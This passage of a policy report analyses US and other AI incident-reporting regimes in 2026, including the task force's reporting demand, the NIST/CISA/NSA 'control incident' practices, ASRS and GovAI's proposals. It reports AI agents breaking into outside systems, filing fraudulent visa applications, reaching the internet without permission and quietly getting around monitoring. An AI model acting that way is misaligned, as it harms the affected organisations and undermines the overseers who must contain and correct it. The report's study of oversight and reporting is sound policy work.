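Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, but Anthropic named none of the organisations involved. It said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked it not to. The first reason is convincing for the server with the software flaw, which other attackers could look for, but much weaker for a visa form that anyone can open. The second reason is better for the form, because an organisation that has done nothing wrong should have some say in whether it is named publicly. The State Department and Philadelphia police both confirmed their involvement.

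Without the names, an agency that runs a similar website can't tell from the report whether to check its own records. Anthropic says it gave less detail about each case for the same reasons it left out the names. This makes the private notices more important, since only they could include the missing detail.

### The demand of 9 October

Anthropic made its disclosures to a body that the White House had only just set up. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with leading AI companies, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is not legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of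 national intelligence (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Five days later, the task force's leaders said in a statement issued through Axios that Anthropic had told them about "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", and that they expected the company to be fully open with the organisations involved and the public. They also said that all AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and that this process "is not optional".

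Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the statement cites no statute. It refers only to the task force's creation and a memorandum of understanding with the developers, neither of which would obviously bind a company that had not signed anything. Curi and colleagues note that the leaders also did not explain how they would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it.

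The practical gaps matter as much as the legal ones. The leaders did not define an incident, name an office to receive reports or list what a report should contain, so a company that wanted to comply on 10 October would have had to guess what to send and where. Read literally, "incidents involving their models" covers every phishing email that a criminal writes with a chatbot.

It would also have had reason to hesitate because one of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Days after companies signed the accord, the FTC had signalled that it might take legal action against AI companies over unsafe products. A company reporting to the task force would therefore be reporting to someone who could bring a case against it. The UK's NCSC, by contrast, is not a regulator.

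Officials' treatment of Anthropic may also have discouraged other companies from reporting incidents. Anthropic had found the incidents itself, told the agencies and briefed the White House, and officials responded by publicly describing its model's actions as fraudulent. That may have been a fair response to 20 false visa applications. But another company with an undisclosed incident could reasonably have concluded that it would be publicly rebuked if it reported the incident and might face no consequences if it didn't.

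### Emil Michael's reporting process

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

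Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, got the job of building a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Citing Bloomberg, Stan adds that participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The system would therefore have to rely on companies' cooperation, at least at first.

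The choice of a defence official is a little odd, because CISA already receives cyber incident reports. Once CISA's rule under the 2022 law is in force, a frontier developer whose model was stolen might have to report the theft both to CISA and through Michael's system. Filing two reports would be a small burden for such a company, and the bigger risk is that neither office passes its report to the other.

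Michael was still working with AI companies on the reporting protocols when the task force met on 12 November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news page. On 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)). The reporting system does not appear to have opened by then, and companies still seem to have no standard way to report incidents almost two months after officials called reporting compulsory.

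### The November proposal on liability

At the same November meeting, task force officials took a much softer line. They urged federal agencies to relax their cyber liability policies so that AI companies would report serious incidents, said an official who requested anonymity because the meeting was private. They argued that the old standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might deter companies from sharing important information. Agencies should limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

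The task force urged agencies to act, but each agency would still have to decide what to do. The official's account does not support Emergent's claims that the result was a 12-month "safe harbor" and that the task force officially announced it. A company's lawyers would want a written rule from the relevant regulator before relying on a safe harbor. By 8 December, Geller was reporting that the White House was still pressing regulators to encourage voluntary sharing.

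Even if every federal regulator agreed, the protection would not stop private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general. The official's account also leaves the meaning of "12 months" unclear. The limit could apply to incidents reported during that time, in which case a company that reports in month 11 would stay protected afterwards, or only to action that regulators take during that time, in which case they could wait and act in month 13.

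There is still a good argument for the proposal. Hoefer points out that the details other developers find useful in a report, such as what failed and when engineers knew, are also useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors. A company that fears a court case will write a vaguer report. The officials' admission that enforcement can deter sharing is sensible, although it is hard to reconcile with their statement of 9 October.

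### Control incidents and near misses

The most detailed part of the US response came from the agencies. On 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that let highly capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

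NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit limits that its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. Actions are uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

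In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The table applies these definitions to several cases.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A Claude model files visa applications on the real website | Probably | Arguable: it compromised no system, but it may have broken the site's rules on acceptable use |
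| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission in May | Probably | Possibly, as a breach of OpenAI's own security policy |
| Hidden text makes a retailer's shopping assistant reveal a discount code | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| Thieves steal an unreleased model | No | Yes |
| A monitor stops an agent just before it leaves its test environment | No, but a near miss | Possibly, as an imminent threat |

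This solves a problem with the older rules. CISA's playbook excludes AI safety, and the EU's test for a serious incident depends on harm. A control incident requires neither an attacker nor harm to outsiders, so the category covers the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply to hacking tests. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the models were taking tests that asked them to hack, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Such a test is better read as implicitly allowing the model to attack only the test's own systems, but Anthropic could have argued that the model was following its instructions and hit the wrong target. Practice 1.3 would remove the doubt by having operators state the limits in the agent's instructions.

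The word "significant" is harder to apply. While reviewing its internal tests, Anthropic found models that had exploited configuration mistakes in their test environments without compromising anything outside. The agencies list exploiting a human configuration mistake as one way a control incident can happen, but a company could decide that such a small case was not significant, or call it a near miss. Under Practice 2.1, each organisation sets its own criteria and severity scores, and the agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work.

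The NSA's press release of 20 October made the threshold less clear by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The document itself includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A manager who read only the press release might fail to report incidents in which agents quietly got around their monitoring.

### Practices 8 to 10

The last three practices are "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". Hoefer explains that the document creates channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The task force's statement doesn't give companies anywhere to send such reports.

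The earlier practices determine whether a company has anything useful to report. Operators should collect and keep evidence, analyse root causes and use logs that are hard to tamper with. They should also rehearse their reporting and give outsiders a way to contact them. Under Practice 7, operators should strengthen and check their containment before restarting an agent, whereas OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

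Anthropic made its October disclosures to the State Department first, then the White House, then the public. This roughly followed the order of practices 8 to 10, which the agencies published a week later. The main difference is the government recipient. Practice 9 directs reports to three agencies with technical staff who can compare cases and warn other organisations, whereas a briefing for the task force informs the people who set policy.

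Those agencies may not be fully separate from the White House either. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which helped write the practices, also tests unreleased models. In November the Associated Press reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A company might be less frank with technical staff if it thinks its report will go straight to political appointees.

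### Whether the three measures fit together

In principle, it makes sense to combine a duty to report with guidance on how to report and protection for those who do. The 2022 US reporting law was designed to do this. The White House's version has the same three parts, but officials produced them separately and they don't yet match.

| | Task force's statement | Key practices | November proposal |
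|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | Any "involving their models" | Significant uninstructed actions by agents, and near misses | Serious security incidents |
| Status | Described as compulsory, with no law cited | Voluntary | Advice to federal agencies |
| Government recipient | Not specified | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Not specified |
| If a company does not report | Unspecified consequences | No penalty | No protection |

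The visa applications show how poorly the scopes match. They prompted the demand, and they probably count as a control incident. But the November proposal concerns cyber liability, and the State Department said the model had not compromised its systems. A company that reported a similar case today might not get the promised protection, even though this is the kind of incident the White House most wanted to hear about. By contrast, Michael's system is meant to cover jailbreaks, but the key practices mostly don't, because in a jailbreak somebody directs the model to misbehave.

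Speed is one clear advantage of the informal approach. Officials issued the demand on the day Anthropic briefed them and the practices a week later, while CISA has spent more than four years on its rule. Frontier developers also depend on the government's goodwill, so some will probably comply with a demand that no court would enforce. The companies that signed the accord are more likely to comply than a smaller developer or an outside testing firm that has never dealt with the White House.

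It is too early to conclude that the measures have failed to produce reports. Anthropic disclosed its incidents before the White House demanded reports, and neither the government nor the companies have published figures on reports since. A separate problem, according to GovAI, is that existing reporting regimes do not reliably lead to independent investigation. The auditors that companies agreed to hire by the end of December might help if the companies let them examine incidents as well as safeguards.

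Suppose a developer discovers this week that its agent entered a hospital's network in October. Under the key practices, it would tell the hospital and then NIST, the NSA and CISA. It would probably also tell the White House to satisfy the task force, since Michael's system is not ready. Its lawyers would then ask whether the health data regulator had adopted the November proposal, whether the protection would outlast the 12 months, and what would stop the hospital's patients from suing. The lawyers would have no written answers, and the developer would need to tell the hospital about the intrusion before they got any.

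## Proposals for better reporting and the record of other industries

When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital, the cyber authorities and the White House each want a report for a different reason. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that governments must work out what they need reports for before they decide who should report and how fast, the questions that many reform proposals address.

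### One form for several purposes

Healey asks which actions and decisions a report should inform. The answer determines when the report is due and what it must contain. US agencies have largely set their reporting rules separately. By the federal government's count, they use 13 forms and 10 websites for incident reports, and only three of the 22 agencies that require such reports accept another agency's form.

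*Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations* (Healey and Dab, 2024) gives examples of how the urgency of a report depends on its purpose. When a ransomware group disrupted Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, officials needed to know immediately to judge the danger to the public. Data for insurers, or for studying which security controls work, can arrive over weeks or months. The 2022 US reporting law sets the same 72-hour deadline for both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023) similarly notes that spotting trends, warning others and responding to an attack each require a different level of detail.

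The table applies this idea to the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

| Purpose | What the recipient needs | How soon | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the victim | The affected page and how the agent got in | Hours | Take the page offline and save the logs |
| Warning others | The flaw and any traces, without the victim's name | A day or two | Tell other agencies to check their systems |
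| Learning | The agent's task, the safeguards that failed and any earlier warning signs | Weeks or months | Help other developers fix their tests |
| Enforcement | What staff knew and when, with the original records | Months, if the company keeps the evidence | Decide whether the company took reasonable care |

A single form due after 72 hours would come too late to help the victim and too early for the developer to explain the causes. The purposes of reporting also conflict, because a frank account that helps other developers learn can also help a prosecutor. A developer could still report everything through one website, provided the site let it add sections over time and the law limited who may read each section and how they may use it.

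### Lessons from nine industries

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examine how other dangerous industries handle these conflicts. They compare seven design choices across US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table shows those choices for US aviation's confidential reporting system and the EU AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable models.

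| Design choice | Options | US aviation's confidential system | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA | Developers, to the AI Office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and rights; the code of practice adds security |
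| How far the danger went | A flaw, a flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm | Mostly flaws and near misses | Actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and publication | Possible regulatory action |

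Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people don't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, while agencies with no power to punish tend to run the systems meant for learning. Reporters may trust those agencies more. A regulator may also have a reason not to seek reports that would make it look bad.

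Near misses matter because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that covers only actual harm will miss most incidents. Near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and researchers agree that people who report themselves should not be punished.

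Anonymity helps individuals who fear losing their jobs, but it makes an incident hard to investigate because nobody can ask the reporter questions. Most compulsory systems for companies are therefore open or confidential. This approach is also appropriate for AI developers, since a regulator will usually need to ask them for more information.

Compulsory reporting can also change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole.

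Wei and Heim excluded attacks on AI systems from their study, so its lessons apply better to a break-in by an AI agent than to the theft of a model. They also did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its drawbacks.

### US aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

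The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA runs it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system.

A pilot who reports gets two protections. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, under a rule that AVweb's *ASRS* quotes. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence as long as the pilot meets the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

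- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. If somebody reports one to ASRS, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agency with the reporter's name.

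Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send an alert without identifying details to an organisation that can fix the problem. They group reports about the same event and may phone a reporter with questions. They then return the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, as proof of reporting, and remove those details from NASA's records. Selected reports go into a public database, and staff destroy the originals. The FAA's *AC 00-46E*, a circular the agency has since replaced, recorded no breach of confidentiality in more than 34 years.

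ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. NASA says the system now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

The evidence that ASRS makes flying safer consists mostly of examples. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA also says that ASRS contributed heavily to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight. But NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports can't be used to estimate this, because it depends on how willing people are to report. ACSF (2026), an aviation safety group, reviewed a related scheme and concluded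 that the scheme's data showed where risk was concentrated but not how much it had changed.

Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had earlier come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times over about three years. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* explains that the FAA mostly reviewed such events one by one to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern.

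### Where the comparison with AI fails

ASRS mostly protects individuals, who are hard to pick out among many thousands of pilots. AI reporting laws mostly apply to companies, and there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report would not hide its identity. A confidential channel for developers' employees might work better. An engineer at OpenAI could have used one in May 2026 to report that agents were exchanging messages without permission, though managers might have guessed who wrote the report if only a small team knew. Wei and Heim add that labour unions help run some of aviation's other schemes, while AI companies have almost no unions.

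Commercial secrecy is also a bigger obstacle in AI than in aviation. An airline loses little by disclosing that a pilot misread a chart, but the cause of an AI incident may lie in training methods that a developer hides from its rivals. Copying ASRS can fail even without that obstacle. NASA runs a similar scheme for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

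Aviation's public database, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), also depends on people not using its reports to cause accidents. Attackers could reuse the text of a published prompt injection, so an AI version of ASRS would have to withhold many of its most useful reports from the public.

Some of ASRS's rules would not suit AI either. NASA destroys original reports to protect the people who wrote them, but investigators of an AI incident need the original logs and transcripts. ASRS also excludes accidents and crimes from its protections, and the same rule would probably leave reports of the attack on Hugging Face unprotected. The aviation model is much better suited to reporting the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in the weeks before the attack than to reporting the attack itself.

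### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI made seven recommendations in its September 2026 brief. The table lists each one with a problem from the 2026 incidents and a practical difficulty.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI did not have to report its agents' behaviour in May and June | Testing produces huge numbers of minor failures |
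| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were not public products | Many tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation | Investigators need legal access and technical staff |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it | An agent or a criminal could remove or fake an identifying mark |
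| Specify which data developers must keep | Developers found several incidents only by searching old records | The records may contain personal data and attract thieves |
| Pilot safe harbours | Reporting can expose a company to penalties | Protection could excuse carelessness |
| Require plans for fixes, check them and share lessons | OpenAI resumed its tests two days after agents took over an internal service | Somebody has to judge whether a fix works |

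The recommendation that reporting cover internal use is the easiest to support, because an agent's victim suffers the same harm whether or not the developer has released the model.

Most of the difficulty with near misses is deciding which ones to report. *AI near misses*, a 2026 opinion article by Tsipursky, proposes an Australian register that would leave out minor errors and cover events that reveal a recurring failure, threaten an important right or service, affect many people, or expose a weakness that could cause serious harm. Under that test, a developer could leave one agent's clumsy attempt to cheat unreported but would have to report a group of agents reaching the internet without permission. Tsipursky would give regulators the full report and publish only a summary. If the report describes a security flaw, even the summary might have to wait until the flaw is fixed.

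The NTSB offers a model for independent investigation. It has no regulatory power, and companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part in its investigations gives them access to the findings. In 2024 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents, alongside compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) calls for the US to build new ways of investigating attacks that use AI.

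METR's investigation left out OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach. An agency with a legal right to the company's records could have examined that response. Such an agency would need people who understand frontier models, many of whom already work for the developers.

Requiring developers to share lessons is harder than requiring them to report incidents. Leading developers already have a sharing agreement, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use it in practice. A sharing requirement would need some way to check what developers had sent.

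### Wider scope and lighter first reports

Arnold and Llerena propose widening the state AI laws to cover events likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking or biology, and safety or security failures. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. An agency would adjust the list through regulations as it learned which events mattered.

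To limit the burden on companies, initial reports would require very little. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the company would send a simple notice and provide the rest once the incident was resolved or officials asked for it. Companies could cover less urgent matters in periodic reports. Officials would have powers to investigate and could share their findings with the federal government and allies.

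The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would both qualify easily, but a company's lawyers could argue at length about whether an event would change the public's understanding of risk. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers exploited unclear rules on handing over safety documents. One denied that a problem was related to safety and later recalled cars because of it. The regulations would therefore need concrete triggers, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into someone else's system.

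Arnold and Llerena are less persuasive on timing. They suggest that deadlines may be relaxed for events like the Hugging Face breach, because only a few incidents need a rapid police response. That may be right for a regulator that wants to learn from the breach, but the victim needs to know immediately. In the Medicare case, the flaw stayed open while OpenAI prepared its account. A better rule would require fast notice to the victim and the cyber authority and allow a slower report to the regulator.

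### Safe harbours

In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. A company with a legal department may respond differently, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible. Governments have begun to offer some protection, such as Australia's limited-use rule and the White House's request that US agencies limit liability, but neither is a full safe harbour for a developer whose agent broke into another system.

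The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Cyber Threat to the Nation’s Water Supply* argues that immunity might encourage companies to share information but would discourage them from investing in prevention. This is a good argument against excusing the incident itself, but a much weaker one against a rule that stops regulators from using a report as evidence and reduces fines for prompt reporting, but still lets victims sue for their losses.

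Aviation's conditions would be a useful starting point, especially the 10-day limit. Under that limit, OpenAI would have lost the protection in the Medicare case because it waited 29 days, while Anthropic's notice about the visa applications might have been just in time or slightly too late.

The words "should have known" would also encourage companies to monitor well, unlike deadlines that start only when a company notices an incident. Under the aviation rule, a company that should have noticed an incident months earlier could not claim the protection by reporting quickly once it noticed.

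The five-year condition would need to change. A pilot may go a whole career without a violation, but a frontier developer does millions of test runs and could lose its protection after one incident, which would give it less reason to report the next. A regulator could instead deny protection to a company that repeated a failure it had promised to fix.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies that commented on CISA's proposed rule raised the common objection that its definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026). ASRS shows that a government body can handle thousands of reports a month if experienced staff sort them quickly and analyse only some in depth. CISA would need to hire such staff before the reports arrived.

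The cost of reporting is a more serious problem for small organisations than for frontier developers. Healey and Dab cite an estimate that some large firms spend up to 40% of their cybersecurity budgets on compliance reports. That figure covers much more than incident reports, but it suggests that another long form could take staff away from security work. A short first notice would largely address this problem if officials allowed organisations enough time to provide the remaining details.

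Short deadlines can also produce unreliable reports. *Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming*, from the law firm Wiley, argues that 24 hours is often too little time to establish the facts. The best response is to let companies state what they don't yet know and correct mistakes without penalty, because punishing honest errors in a first notice would encourage companies to delay reporting.

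The risk of leaks is harder to address. Comments on CISA's rule also raised concerns about how much sensitive information the government would collect from victims. ASRS's long record of confidentiality is encouraging, but a list of unfixed flaws would be much more useful to a spy than reports of pilots' mistakes. Governments can reduce the risk by collecting less information. A first notice could identify the affected product and the temporary safeguard, while the company kept the working exploit until an investigator needed it.

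Compulsory reporting may also force companies to supply evidence against themselves. *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* (Ellis, 2021) supports a federal duty to report incidents but argues that it should include incentives to report while the government can still help. Sending reports to a body other than the regulator, as aviation does with NASA, could protect companies that report honest mistakes. The protection should not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and regulators should remain free to gather their own evidence.

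The complaint about duplicated reporting duties is getting stronger as governments add new ones. *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the UK government would also require large and medium-sized businesses to report attacks. Healey and Dab suggest a clearinghouse that would receive every report and forward the details to the agencies that need them. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does this for incidents such as pollution and rail accidents.

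A clearinghouse would suit AI incidents well, because in the first hours a developer may not know whether it has a security breach, a safety failure or both. But it would put more secrets in one place, and companies would trust it less if it automatically forwarded their reports to enforcement agencies. Congress would still have to decide which agencies could see each part of a report and what they could use it for.
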